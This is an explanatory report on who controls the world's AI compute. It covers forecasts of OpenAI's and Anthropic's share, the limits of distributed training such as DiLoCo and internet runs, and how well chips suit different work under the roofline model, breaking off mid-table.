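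A tenant such as OpenAI or Anthropic chooses which jobs its rented chips run. It can stop a training run, withdraw a model, or move the chips from serving customers to research. It can't make the owner keep supplying it after the contract ends, and it may have no say over chips that a cloud company uses to serve the tenant's models. A tenant with a long lease also isn't free to leave. Anthropic has promised Google at least $114.5 billion by 2033, Amazon $110 billion by 2036 and Microsoft $44.9 billion. Anthropic owes this money even if it doesn't use the capacity, Hindustan Times reports.

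Chipmakers control additions to the stock. Nvidia can decide who gets scarce chips first, and it can withhold repairs and software updates. No one has shown that it can switch off chips it has already sold, and it said in 2025 that they contain no kill switch. Refusing to sell to a company would still reduce that company's share quickly, because the newest chips make up so much of the total. A company that received no new chips for a year while the world's stock tripled would end up with a third of its former share. Nvidia relies on TSMC in Taiwan to make its chips, and TSMC relies on ASML in the Netherlands for its most advanced chipmaking machines.

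States can override all three. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, explain why governments can regulate AI effectively through compute. Large collections of chips are easy to detect, regulators can count chips and keep them from particular people, and very few companies can produce them. A government could therefore see who is developing large models, direct compute towards some uses, and enforce rules against others. Sastry and colleagues also warn that these abilities could threaten privacy and concentrate power in the government's hands.

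Which state has that hold depends on the part of the supply chain. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) distinguishes between the country where the machines are located, the cloud company's home country and the chip designer's home country. The United States is strong on all three. More than 70% of the world's AI compute is there, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026), and the share is growing. Measured by location, the United States therefore passes the majority test that every company except Nvidia fails. The American government can ban exports and, with a legal basis, order a data centre to stop. Running the machines itself would be much harder, because it would need the companies' engineers and software.

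### Forecasts of a larger share

All these results are for the end of 2025, and some forecasters expect them to change quickly. In May 2026, Epoch AI gave a deliberately simple illustration. Suppose the top two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their capacity every year, while the world total triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

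This gives the pair 41% after two and a half years, half after 3.2 years, and 84% after five, which Epoch AI rounds to about 80%. The starting share is about right, since Epoch AI later estimated that the two accounted for 18% of running chips at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, or 24% if it takes six.

Small changes in the growth rates make a very large difference:

| Developers' yearly growth | World's yearly growth | Share after five years | Time to reach half |
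|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 3-fold | 84% | 3.2 years |
| 4-fold | 2.6-fold | impossible, over 100% | 2.1 years |
| 3-fold | 2.6-fold | 41% | 6.4 years |
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 20% | never |

The 2.6-fold rate is the latest measured growth of the world's 8-bit compute. The threefold rate for the developers matches the growth in OpenAI's spending reported in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, though spending is only a rough guide to capacity.

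The illustration can't run for long on its own terms. If s is the pair's share, the fraction of new chips they need in a year is

s × (4 − 1) ÷ (3 − 1) = 1.5 × s

They need 30% of new supply in the first year, 40% in the second and 53% in the third. By the fifth year they need 95%, and in the sixth they would need more than the industry makes. At that point, either their growth has to slow to the world's rate or the world's rate has to rise.

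The world total may also not keep tripling every year. Five years of tripling would raise it from 20 million H100e to nearly 5 billion. At 1,000 H100e per megawatt, they would draw almost 5,000 gigawatts, more than the world's power stations now generate on average. Chips that were five times as efficient would still need about 1,000 gigawatts.

Epoch AI expects money to become the limit. Once the leading developers have used up the headroom, fourfold growth would require capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, even with better chips. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. However, Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, uses Anthropic's case to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

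Epoch AI expected hyperscalers' capital spending to rise about 70% in 2026, but Understanding AI reports that the five companies spent $230 billion in the third quarter, 118% more than a year earlier. If the usual proportion of that money goes to chips, the world's computing power will grow faster than Epoch AI expected, and the two developers will have to outpace that growth to gain share. Opposition to data centres could slow everyone's growth. Many candidates campaigned against data centres in the November 2026 elections, in which the Democrats won both houses of Congress.

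Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, made a bolder forecast in an August 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*. He said that Anthropic and OpenAI were taking about a third of the compute coming online that year, and later put it at about 30%. He expected them to take 40 to 50% in 2027 and to control most of the world's usable computing power by the end of 2028. His figures for 2026 and 2027 are close to the 30% and 40% in the illustration.

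His claim about 2028 requires a larger jump. He forecast that the world would add 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and roughly 70 in 2028. Converting H100e to power at OpenAI's ratio gives about 17 gigawatts running worldwide at the end of 2025, of which the two developers had 3.3. If they take 30% of the additions in 2026 and 45% in 2027, they reach about 35 gigawatts, or 36% of the total. To pass half of the total in 2028, they would need roughly 70 to 80% of that year's additions, the range Patel mentioned. Taking 75% would bring their share of the total to 52%, while taking 50% would bring it to 42%.

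Patel adds that newer chips do more computation per watt, which helps whoever has the newest fleet. If each year's chips do 1.5 times as much per watt as the previous year's, the 52% becomes nearly 60%, but the 42% becomes only 45% because the other buyers are getting new chips too. A majority by the end of 2028 therefore depends on the two developers outbidding almost everyone else that year.

Patel thinks they can, because they earn more from a megawatt than others do. Compute cost them $10 to 15 million per megawatt a year, while Anthropic's revenue had reached as much as $50 million. But he says almost anyone can now cover the $10 to 15 million by serving a freely available model, so the price has started to rise. He thinks the two would have to pay $25 to 50 million per megawatt to get 70% of the market, and he isn't sure that Google, Meta or Amazon would sell that much. Rules or safety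 worries that keep the developers from selling their best models would also reduce what they could bid.

Google, rather than OpenAI or Anthropic, has already paid a price like that. Its deal with SpaceX comes to about $48 million per megawatt a year if the 110,000 GPUs are Blackwells. That may include a premium for getting capacity at short notice, but it suggests that a company with large profits elsewhere can outbid a developer that earns more from each chip.

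The evidence from 2026 is mixed so far. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year and installation takes three months, OpenAI and Anthropic would need to add nearly 8 million H100e to take 30% of the year's additions. OpenAI would add over 5 million of that if it quadruples its capacity, as Epoch AI expected. Anthropic would then have to finish the year with a total of about 3.6 million. Its third-quarter spending implied that it had only 1.8 to 2.4 million, a share of the world total that had hardly changed since December. Large deliveries from SpaceX, Amazon and Google could close the gap, but Patel himself said in an earlier interview that it would be "really tough" for Anthropic to get well above five gigawatts by the end of the year.

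AI 2027's compute forecast, published in April 2025, was more cautious about concentration, predicting that each of the leading one to three AI companies would have 15 to 20% of the world's AI compute in December 2027. Its forecast for the world total has been close so far. Growth of 2.25-fold a year implied about 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, and chip designers had sold about 20 million. OpenAI had 11 to 15% of the chips in operation by then, depending on the installation delay. If it reaches 7 million H100e by the end of 2026, it would have about 17% of an extrapolated 42 million in operation, which would put it in the forecast range a year early. Both 2026 figures are projections, not measurements.

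### Whether a lead short of a majority can be decisive

The two Patels gave several reasons to think a modest lead could grow by itself. Training has large economies of scale, because a developer pays once to teach a model a skill and then sells the result to millions of users. When compute is scarce, the developer with the best model earns the most from each chip and can bid for more. Wider use may also provide more data to learn from. The last reason is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. A developer could then use its compute to run AI researchers, and the developer with the most compute could run the most of them. On this view, a lead matters long before the developer has half of the world's compute, because no rival can stop the process once it is under way.

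The opposing argument is that rivals have enough compute to build large models even though the leader has more. Epoch AI says that a developer with a million H100e could run dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once (GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model of 2023), and four developers had about that much at the end of 2025. Rivals can also catch up as methods improve. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, so a rival with a third of the leader's compute could match the leader's present models about a year later without buying more chips.

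Events in 2026 seem to favour this side. Google owned more AI compute than anyone, yet SemiAnalysis ranked it fifth among AI companies in July, according to 蕃新聞. Anthropic began the year with about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute, and by the summer its yearly revenue was growing by about as much each month as OpenAI's. However, SemiAnalysis attributes Google's fall partly to the TPUs it had leased to Anthropic. If so, Google's case is a reason not to infer control from ownership, and a lead in compute that a developer can actually use might still be worth a great deal.

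Much of the disagreement is about time. When everyone's fleet is growing at the same rate, a lead in size is equivalent to a lead in months:

lead in years = ln(ratio of the two fleets) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

OpenAI had about 1.46 times Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025. If both grow fourfold a year, Anthropic is a little over three months behind. Rivals can tolerate a lead of that length at the current pace of research. But Dwarkesh Patel suggests that recursive self-improvement could bring three to six years of progress in a single year, and a three-month lead would then equal 10 to 20 months of progress at today's speed. Someone who expects that acceleration has reason to worry about a developer with 15% of the world's compute, while someone who doesn't can reasonably wait for a much larger share before worrying.

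## Whether many servers can do the work of a supercomputer

A developer with 15% of the world's compute can't necessarily put all of it to work on one calculation. Adding up FLOP/s gives the right answer only for machines that never have to wait for each other. When several machines share a job, the time it takes is roughly

time = time for the part that can't be divided + (time for the rest on one machine ÷ number of machines) + time spent exchanging results

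Adding machines shortens only the work that can be divided among them, and it often increases the time they spend exchanging data.

### The part that can't be divided

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made the argument about indivisible work in 1967. If a fraction s of a job can't be divided, N machines speed the job up by a factor of

speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)

Suppose a job takes one machine 1,000 hours, and 10 of those hours can't be divided, so s is 1%. With 1,000 machines, the other 990 hours shrink to about one, and the job takes 11 hours. With a million machines it takes slightly over 10 hours. The larger fleet has a thousand times as many FLOP/s, but it finishes this job only 10% faster.

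Amdahl's law assumes that the job stays the same size. John Gustafson, of Sandia National Laboratories, pointed out in 1988 that people with bigger machines usually run bigger jobs, such as a weather forecast on a finer grid, and that the part of the job that can't be split among processors often grows very little. The law is therefore a poor argument against large machines in general, though it limits how quickly any particular job can finish.

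### The cost of exchanging results

In a weather simulation, each machine calculates what happens in its own block of the atmosphere. Before each time step, it needs the latest values from the edges of the neighbouring blocks. If a block is 100 cells long on each side, about 6% of its cells are on the surface. If the same atmosphere is divided among a thousand times as many machines, each block is only 10 cells long on each side, and 49% of its cells are on the surface. Each machine then has much less to calculate but has to send nearly half of its results to other machines.

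Distance adds a delay that money can't remove. A signal in optical fibre takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, so machines 2,000 km apart wait at least 20 milliseconds for a reply. A simulation that takes 10 milliseconds to calculate each step and then waits for that reply runs at no more than a third of its full speed.

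AI training exchanges results less often but sends far more each time. In the simplest arrangement, data parallelism, several groups of machines each have a copy of the model and process part of a batch of training data. Each group works out an update, which has one adjustment for every number in the model, and the groups average their updates before starting the next batch. For a model of one trillion numbers in 16-bit format, the update is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Sending it over a 10-gigabit link takes

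16 trillion bits ÷ 10 billion bits per second = 1,600 seconds

and over a 400-gigabit link it takes 40 seconds.

The usual method of combining updates, called all-reduce, nearly doubles these times. In one common version, M machines form a ring and divide the update into M parts. Each machine passes a part to its neighbour, which adds its own values and passes on the result. After M − 1 rounds, each machine has the finished sum for one part, and it takes another M − 1 rounds to copy the finished parts to everyone. Each machine has then sent

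2 × (M − 1) ÷ M

times the size of the update. That is 1.75 times for eight machines and almost exactly twice for a hundred.

The table gives the times for several connections. The home speed is a typical one from Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). The last row is for a rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs that sends data over 72 links at once.

| Connection | Bits per second | Sending the update once | Combining it among many machines |
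|---|---|---|---|
| Home upload | 60 million | 3 days | 6 days |
| 10-gigabit link | 10 billion | 1,600 seconds | 3,200 seconds |
| 400-gigabit link | 400 billion | 40 seconds | 80 seconds |
| All the outside links of one rack | 28.8 trillion | 0.6 seconds | 1.1 seconds |

How much an 80-second exchange slows the work depends on how long the machines calculate between exchanges. If a batch takes five seconds and the machines must then wait 80 seconds for the combined update, they are idle 94% of the time. Clusters avoid this by splitting the update among thousands of links, and the network that does so is much of the difference between a supercomputer and a hall full of servers.

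### Google against Titan

Outside estimates from early 2012 gave Google about 1.8 million servers and 40 petaFLOP/s (one petaFLOP/s is 10^15 operations per second). The sceptic in the 2014 discussion preferred a single supercomputer, Titan, to Google's whole fleet. TOP500 (2012), a twice-yearly list of the fastest supercomputers, recorded 17.59 petaFLOP/s for Titan in November 2012, so Google seemed to have more than twice Titan's power.

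The Google figure is a number of servers multiplied by an assumed speed, which works out at about 22 billion operations per second for each server. Google had published neither number, and the same method gives very different results with other guesses. In CircleID's *Google Surpasses Supercomputer Community, Unnoticed?*, Brough Turner estimated that Google had at least 50 petaFLOP/s as early as 2008, from only 500,000 servers. He started from Intel's claim of about 80 billion operations per second for a processor, assumed two processors per server, and reduced the resulting 160 billion to 100 billion to be cautious.

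Turner's starting figure was probably twice as high as it should have been. A processor of that type had four cores, each of which could do four 64-bit operations per clock tick, so at 2.5 billion ticks per second it could do 40 billion operations per second. Intel's figure must have been for 32-bit numbers or for both processors together. Correcting this would lower Turner's estimate to 25 petaFLOP/s.

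The number of servers was just as uncertain. The Register's *Googlenet runs on '900,000 servers'* (2011) reports an estimate that Jonathan Koomey derived from Google's electricity use. At 22 billion operations per second each, 900,000 servers come to 20 petaFLOP/s, about the same as Titan. MIT Technology Review's *What It Takes to Power Google* (2011) reports that Google later disclosed an average use of 260 megawatts. That is 289 watts per server for 900,000 servers, but only 144 for 1.8 million, and 144 watts is rather low for a server and its share of the cooling. The disclosed figure therefore fits the smaller count better, though both counts could have been right for their dates because Google kept adding servers.

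Titan's 17.59 petaFLOP/s, by contrast, was measured with the Linpack test, in which the whole machine solves one enormous set of equations in 64-bit arithmetic. Titan's rated speed was 27.1 petaFLOP/s, so it lost about a third in the test. Google's 40 petaFLOP/s is a rated speed, so the comparable figure for Titan is 27.1. Nobody ran Linpack across Google's servers, so we don't know how much speed they would have lost. A slow network also lowers a Linpack result relatively little, because the test does a lot of arithmetic for each number it exchanges.

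Google's servers were also spread over roughly 40 data centres, by The Register's count. An average centre would have had 45,000 servers and a rated speed of 1 petaFLOP/s, about a twenty-seventh of Titan's. On the 2012 TOP500 list, 23 machines had measured speeds of at least 1 petaFLOP/s. TOP500 requires all of a system's machines to be in one data centre. Turner considered this rule dated, and thought that under it Google might miss the top of the list but would take more than 20 places.

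The connections inside each data centre were slow as well. Turner says Google linked its servers with gigabit Ethernet, which is a tenth as fast as the 10-gigabit link in the table. That was good enough for many purposes, and 188 of the 500 systems on the 2012 list used it, but none of the ten fastest did.

Simon Waters, who had worked with supercomputers, explained in a comment on Turner's article why this mattered. One simulation he knew had to add up values from the entire simulated world at every time step, as well as exchange data between neighbouring blocks. The sceptic was right about work like that. But in searching the web, scanning radio signals or testing millions of molecules one at a time, each server can work without the others' results, so nearly all of Google's rated speed would have been usable. Titan may well have been better for most of the problems people run on supercomputers,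 but people use supercomputers for those problems because ordinary servers can't handle them.

### Science on separate machines

In 2011 Google offered outside researchers a billion core-hours for scientific work that can easily be split into separate parts. The programme, called Exacycle, ran their calculations on processors that Google's own services had left idle. A billion core-hours is equivalent to about 114,000 processor cores running for a year. At eight cores per server, that is about 14,000 servers, or less than 1% of 1.8 million servers.

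Kai Kohlhoff at Google, Vijay Pande at Stanford and their colleagues used Exacycle to study how a cell-surface protein, which asthma drugs and beta blockers act on, changes shape when it switches on. Their simulation repeatedly calculated the forces on every atom and moved the atoms very slightly. Each step covers a few millionths of a billionth of a second and can't begin until the previous step has finished, so a million servers can't simulate one long stretch of time a million times faster than one server could.

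The researchers got around this by running a great many short simulations from different starting shapes, each of which could run without results from the others. They then combined the simulations using a Markov state model, which sorts the protein's shapes into groups and estimates how likely the protein is to move from each group to another. The simulations, which the team described in 2014, totaled about two milliseconds, a length that had previously required a specially built supercomputer. However, the model can't include a change of shape that none of the short simulations made.

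Folding@home, which Pande founded, does similar work on volunteers' home computers. More than a million people took part in 2020, when the project turned to the virus that causes COVID-19. At its peak it reached 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second, which was 138 times Titan's Linpack speed and, according to Epoch AI, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. Both comparisons overstate Folding@home's relative speed, because it does most of its arithmetic in 32-bit format. The volunteers' computers simulated a total of a tenth of a second of the viral proteins' motion. The results suggested that the spike, the protein the virus uses to enter cells, opens much wider than experiments had shown.

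A slow home connection hardly mattered, because each computer downloaded a small piece of work, calculated for hours, and sent back the result. Training a model is much harder to divide this way. Epoch AI calculates that 100 days at Folding@home's peak speed would provide about 2 × 10^25 operations, enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-4. But it also calculates that home computers would need 5,000 years to train DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, if they exchanged a full update after every batch.

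### Training with fewer exchanges

Researchers have reduced that problem mainly by making the machines exchange results less often. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which a team at Google DeepMind published in 2023. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and trains it alone, on its own data, for a fixed number of steps. The sites then work out how far their copies have moved:

average change = (1 ÷ M) × sum over the M sites of (old numbers − the site's new numbers)

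A separate rule adjusts the shared model using this average and the direction of earlier changes. Every site then receives the adjusted model and starts again.

The DiLoCo paper found that sites could train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, which cuts the traffic 500-fold. If the trillion-number model takes five seconds per step, the sites calculate for about 42 minutes between exchanges. Combining their results over a 400-gigabit link adds 80 seconds, or 3%. Over a 10-gigabit link it adds 53 minutes, so the machines would be idle more than half the time even with DiLoCo.

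The copies of the model diverge while they train separately, and training becomes less efficient as the number of sites grows. According to results that Epoch AI cites, going from one site to eight has the same effect as training with a third less compute. If efficiency kept falling at the same rate, 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single cluster to make an equally good model. This estimate is very uncertain because it extrapolates far beyond the eight sites measured.

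DiLoCo has to send the whole model at once, so the links still need to be fast during the exchange. A 2025 version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends one part of the model at a time while training continues, and shortens the numbers it sends to 4 bits. These changes let it work with about a hundredth of the bandwidth that ordinary data parallelism needs.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by Arthur Douillard, Keith Rush, Yani Donchev and colleagues at Google, describes a way to train a model across many sites without their having to keep pace with each other. A central program collects updates from whichever groups of machines are ready and carries on without the rest. The team used eight groups to train a model of 5 billion numbers on a trillion tokens (short pieces of text or images). The model averaged 69.8 on text tests, compared with 70.1 for one trained the ordinary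 way, and its training used about a hundredth of the bandwidth.

This design helps most when machines break down often. Douillard and colleagues simulated a fleet of 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, so one failed every 26 seconds. The fleet did useful work 58% of the time with ordinary training and 88% of the time when split into eight separate groups. The real experiments used only thousands of chips.

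The team also tested whether machines that are free for part of the day could join a training run. When one extra group occasionally joined the usual four, decoupled training of a small model finished 10% sooner, but ordinary training took 7% longer because adding the machines took more time than they saved. A company with idle chips in several places could therefore use some of them for training if its scheduling software can release them.

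These test scores look better than one would expect if training across eight sites loses a third of the compute. Decoupled DiLoCo may have improved on the original DiLoCo, but both findings could also be right, since test scores may barely change when a model gets somewhat less training. The largest model that Douillard and colleagues trained this way had 9 billion parameters. They report that the method compares better with ordinary training as models grow, but nobody has published a test on a model close to the size of the leading ones.

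### Training over the internet

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between large companies that train a model across several of their own clusters and communities that pool their machines over the internet. The communities have published more about their results, but their models are much smaller.

Prime Intellect, a company that organises such runs, trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. Using DiLoCo, the machines exchanged results every 100 steps and sent them as 8-bit numbers. They calculated for about 38 minutes between exchanges, and each exchange took 7 minutes, or 16% of the total time. Epoch AI estimates that the model was about as capable as an ordinary one trained with a similar amount of compute at around the same time, so the loss of quality was probably modest.

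The companies Pluralis Research and Nous Research have also trained models this way, with 8 billion and 40 billion parameters respectively. All three runs used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations, about a thousandth of what the largest models of 2025 needed. In December 2025 a network called Templar was training a model with 72 billion parameters at about 9 × 10^17 operations per second. A leading AI data centre could train about 300 times faster.

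Some kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning, are easier to run over the internet. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the model to favour the better ones. Each machine can generate attempts without communicating with the others, using a copy of the model that is a few steps out of date. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines or groups of machines to further train an existing model with 32 billion parameters. Generating attempts took four times as much compute as adjusting the model. As developers move more of their training to reinforcement learning, they can run more of it on scattered machines.

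Training runs over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for the largest runs in data centres. If both rates lasted, the internet runs would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen this decade. It thinks better methods can deal with the slow connections, but that these projects will struggle to gather enough chips. Its comparisons with Folding@home and Bitcoin's network suggest that today's training networks could grow 30-fold to 3,000-fold.

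### Training across a company's own sites

Large companies already have the chips and can pay for private fibre between their data centres. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several buildings, probably two to four of them close together, according to Epoch AI. In May 2025 Nvidia tested training a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centres 1,000 km apart. Microsoft has described plans for a network that would let its distant AI data centres train a model together.

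In 2025, Epoch AI worked out what a much larger training run would need. The hypothetical run would use 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of fibre and drawing 10 gigawatts in total. The sites would train a model with 72 trillion parameters for 100 days, using about 5 × 10^28 operations. Each batch would take 4.8 seconds, and Epoch AI limited the exchange of data between sites to a quarter of a second per batch so that the network would add no more than 5% to the training time.

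The update for this model is about 1.15 quadrillion bits. Epoch AI avoids the usual doubling by sending data around the ring in both directions at once, so the time for an exchange is

1.15 quadrillion bits ÷ 6 quadrillion bits per second + 24 milliseconds of travel = about 220 milliseconds

A link of that speed would carry 30 times as much data as MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost only $410 million, compared with roughly $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the racks of chips.

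Epoch AI's weakest assumption is its batch size of 1.1 billion tokens, which it extrapolates from research on smaller models. DeepSeek v3 was trained with batches of at most 63 million tokens. With batches that small, the sites would have to exchange updates every 0.27 seconds, and exchanges of 0.22 seconds would make training take about 80% longer unless they overlapped with the calculation. DiLoCo would help but would somewhat reduce the model's quality.

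*Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, an earlier and less optimistic estimate by Epoch AI, found that moving data would start to limit training runs beyond about 2 × 10^28 operations, and that delays would make runs of 2 × 10^31 operations impractical. According to the paper, much larger batches might overcome these limits. The 10-gigawatt plan would use two and a half times as many operations as the lower limit, and relies on such batches.

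Distance alone doesn't seem to rule out training a leading model at many sites, but the evidence is mostly calculation. In 2026, Epoch AI still described training clusters that span several campuses as uncommon, and said that developers had demonstrated them only on models smaller than the leading ones. It expects companies to prefer single campuses as long as they can get enough electricity for them, because distant sites make a training run more complicated and more likely to fail.

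### The share in the largest cluster

A reader can get a rough idea of how much of a fleet could work on one tightly coupled job by dividing

largest-cluster share = H100e in the developer's largest cluster ÷ H100e the developer uses

At the end of 2025, the Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic had about 470,000 of the 1.19 million H100e that Anthropic used, or 40%. Because Anthropic's total is uncertain, the share could be between 27% and 56%. The campus had about 3% of the world's running chips, and all the chips Anthropic used made up 7%.

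The share also depends heavily on when new buildings started up. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* puts the campus at only 300,000 H100e until 23 December 2025, when it counts four more buildings as operational because satellite images showed that their roofs and generators looked complete. Epoch AI says its dates for the largest sites may be off by three months. If the four buildings started up in January, the share at the end of 2025 was 25%.

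The buildings on a campus don't necessarily form one cluster, either. Epoch AI counts nearby buildings as one data centre whether or not a network joins them. Each building in Indiana has about 43,000 H100e, so if every building worked alone, Anthropic's largest cluster would have had only 4% of the company's compute. The real share is probably much higher, because Amazon describes the project as one cluster spanning many buildings.

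OpenAI's fleet was larger than Anthropic's but more spread out. The largest site it used at the end of 2025 was Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Atlanta, with about 370,000 H100e. That was 21% of OpenAI's 1.74 million if it had the whole campus, but Epoch AI lists Microsoft as a user too. Oracle's Abilene campus had about 250,000, or 14%. Anthropic therefore probably had the larger single site, but this isn't certain because Epoch AI's estimates for these campuses could each be wrong by a factor of 1.3.

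Linking campuses could change OpenAI's result considerably. Epoch AI expected the Atlanta campus to have about 740,000 H100e by the middle of 2026, and a sister campus in Wisconsin already had about 450,000. If Microsoft's network let the two train one model, they would form a cluster of nearly 1.2 million H100e, as much as Anthropic's entire fleet had six months earlier.

Developers don't always use all of their largest cluster for one job. In late 2024, Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s, about 15% of its AI compute at the time. The largest training run it disclosed in 2025, for Llama 4 Behemoth, used 32,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI.

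## Whether the chips suit the new work

How well a chip suits a task depends partly on its speed in the number format the task needs. It also depends on how many operations the task does for each byte it fetches from memory, because a chip can't calculate with data that hasn't arrived. The task must fit in the chip's memory or be shared among several chips. It also needs software that runs on the chip. A program written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, won't run on a TPU until someone rewrites it.

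A lack of software can leave suitable circuits unused for years. Intel's recent server processors have circuits for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), much like a GPU's tensor cores. *Sizing Up Compute Engines For HPC Work At 64-Bit Precision*, from The Next Platform, reports no known use of them for scientific simulation, though such use would be possible.

### The roofline model

Memory often holds a chip back more than arithmetic does. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2009), in *Roofline*, gave a simple model for working out which of the two sets the limit:

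attainable speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that can move between the chip and its memory. On a graph of speed against operations per byte, the line slopes upwards until it reaches the peak and then stays flat, like a roof. The corner is called the ridge point:

ridge point = peak arithmetic speed ÷ memory bandwidth

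An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and NVIDIA gives its memory bandwidth as 3.35 trillion bytes per second. Its ridge point is therefore about 295 operations per byte. A task that does fewer operations per byte leaves some of the arithmetic circuits idle because data doesn't arrive fast enough.

Ridge points vary widely between chips. *GQLA* (2026) compares the H800 and the H20-3e, two Nvidia chips designed to comply with American export rules. The H800's ridge point is also about 295. The H20-3e has more memory bandwidth but only about a seventh of the arithmetic speed, so its ridge point is about 31. A task that does one operation per byte should run at least as fast on the H20-3e as on the H800, although the H20-3e counts for only about a seventh as much in H100e.

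### Training and serving on one H100

Training consists mostly of multiplying large matrices. If each matrix has n numbers on a side, one multiplication takes about 2n³ operations. The chip has to read two matrices and write a third, which in 16-bit format is 6n² bytes, so it does

2n³ ÷ 6n² = n ÷ 3 operations per byte

Multiplying two matrices with 8,192 numbers on a side takes about 2,730 operations per byte moved, or nine times the ridge point. An H100 does the arithmetic in 1.1 milliseconds and moves the data in 0.12. In practice the chip has to read some of the data more than once, but moving the data could take about nine times as long before it took longer than the arithmetic.

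Chips get fairly close to their rated speed on this kind of work. According to *Democratizing AI* (2025), Nvidia's A100 reached 90% of its peak on very large matrices, and the GH200, which has the same type of GPU as the H100, reached 82%.

When a language model writes text for one user, it produces one token at a time, and the chip has to read all the model's parameters for each one. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB in 16-bit format. Each token requires about two operations per parameter, or 16 billion in total, which is one operation per byte read. An H100 takes at least 4.8 milliseconds to read 16 GB, so it can produce at most about 210 tokens per second. At that rate, it does 3.35 trillion operations per second, or 0.3% of its peak.

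Serving many users at once helps because the chip can read the parameters once and use them for everybody. But the chip also has to read each user's stored context, the intermediate results that the model keeps for the conversation so far. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) includes both in its formula for the fastest possible step:

minimum time per token = (bytes of parameters + bytes of stored context) ÷ memory bandwidth

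A typical model of this size stores about 131,000 bytes for each token of context. The table applies the formula to an H100:

| Users at once | Tokens of context per user | Minimum time per token | Total tokens per second | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 4.8 milliseconds | 210 | 0.3% |
| 30 | 500 | 5.4 milliseconds | 5,600 | 9% |
| 300 | 500 | 10.6 milliseconds | 28,000 | 46% |
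| 60 | 8,000 | 23.6 milliseconds | 2,500 | 5% |

With 300 users, an H100 produces over 130 times as much text as it does for one, and each user waits only about twice as long for a token. Long conversations undo most of this gain. 60 users with 8,000-token conversations nearly fill the chip's 80 GB of memory, and it spends most of its time reading their contexts. These figures are upper limits, so actual servers perform worse.

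Reading a user's prompt is much more like training. The model can process all the prompt's tokens together, so each parameter the chip fetches is used for many tokens. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) finds that this phase can approach peak speed. A company that handles long documents and gives short answers can therefore use much more of its chips' rated speed than one whose users have long conversations.

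Training also needs more memory than inference. The usual method stores the parameters, the latest adjustments, and running averages of earlier adjustments, which together take about 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 GB for the 8-billion-parameter model. One H100 can easily run this model but can't train it the usual way on its own.

### The speed of 64-bit arithmetic

Many scientific simulations fail the first check, on number format. From 2012 to 2020, the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips rose about eightfold on their ordinary circuits, according to The Next Platform, and it rose another 3.5-fold with the H100. It has hardly risen since. The table gives speeds in trillions of operations per second, mostly from NVIDIA:

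| Chip | 64-bit, ordinary circuits | 64-bit, tensor cores | 8-bit | 8-bit speed ÷ best 64-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 9.7 | 19.5 | 624 | 32 |
| H100 (2022) | 34 | 67 | 1,979 | 30 |
| B200 (2024) | 37 | 37 | 4,500 | 120 |
| B300 (2025) | 1.25 | 1.25 | 4,500 | 3,600 |
| Rubin (2026) | 33 | none listed | 17,500 | 530 |

The H100e is a poor guide to Rubin's speed in other formats. Rubin counts as 8.8 H100s at 8 bits and 4 at 16 bits, but is no faster than a single H100 at 64 bits.

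The B300 is an even more extreme case. A million of them would count as about 2.3 million H100e, more than OpenAI used at the end of 2025, but would do only 1.25 × 10^18 native 64-bit operations per second. Frontier, a scientific supercomputer at Oak Ridge that opened in 2022, has 37,632 AMD chips with a combined rating of 1.8 × 10^18. Each B300 does 1.25 trillion of these operations per second, fewer than a good server CPU. The Next Platform lists 8.2 trillion for Intel's top model and 11 trillion for AMD's.

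Nvidia's defence is that memory bandwidth limits most simulations anyway. Dan Ernst, who is responsible for its supercomputing products, made this argument in an interview that TechBriefly (2026) summarises. The roofline model lets us test it. The B300's memory bandwidth is 8 trillion bytes per second, and Rubin's is 22 trillion (or 19.2 trillion, on another of Nvidia's pages). The attainable 64-bit speeds on ordinary circuits, again in trillions per second, are:

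| Operations per byte | H100 | B300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
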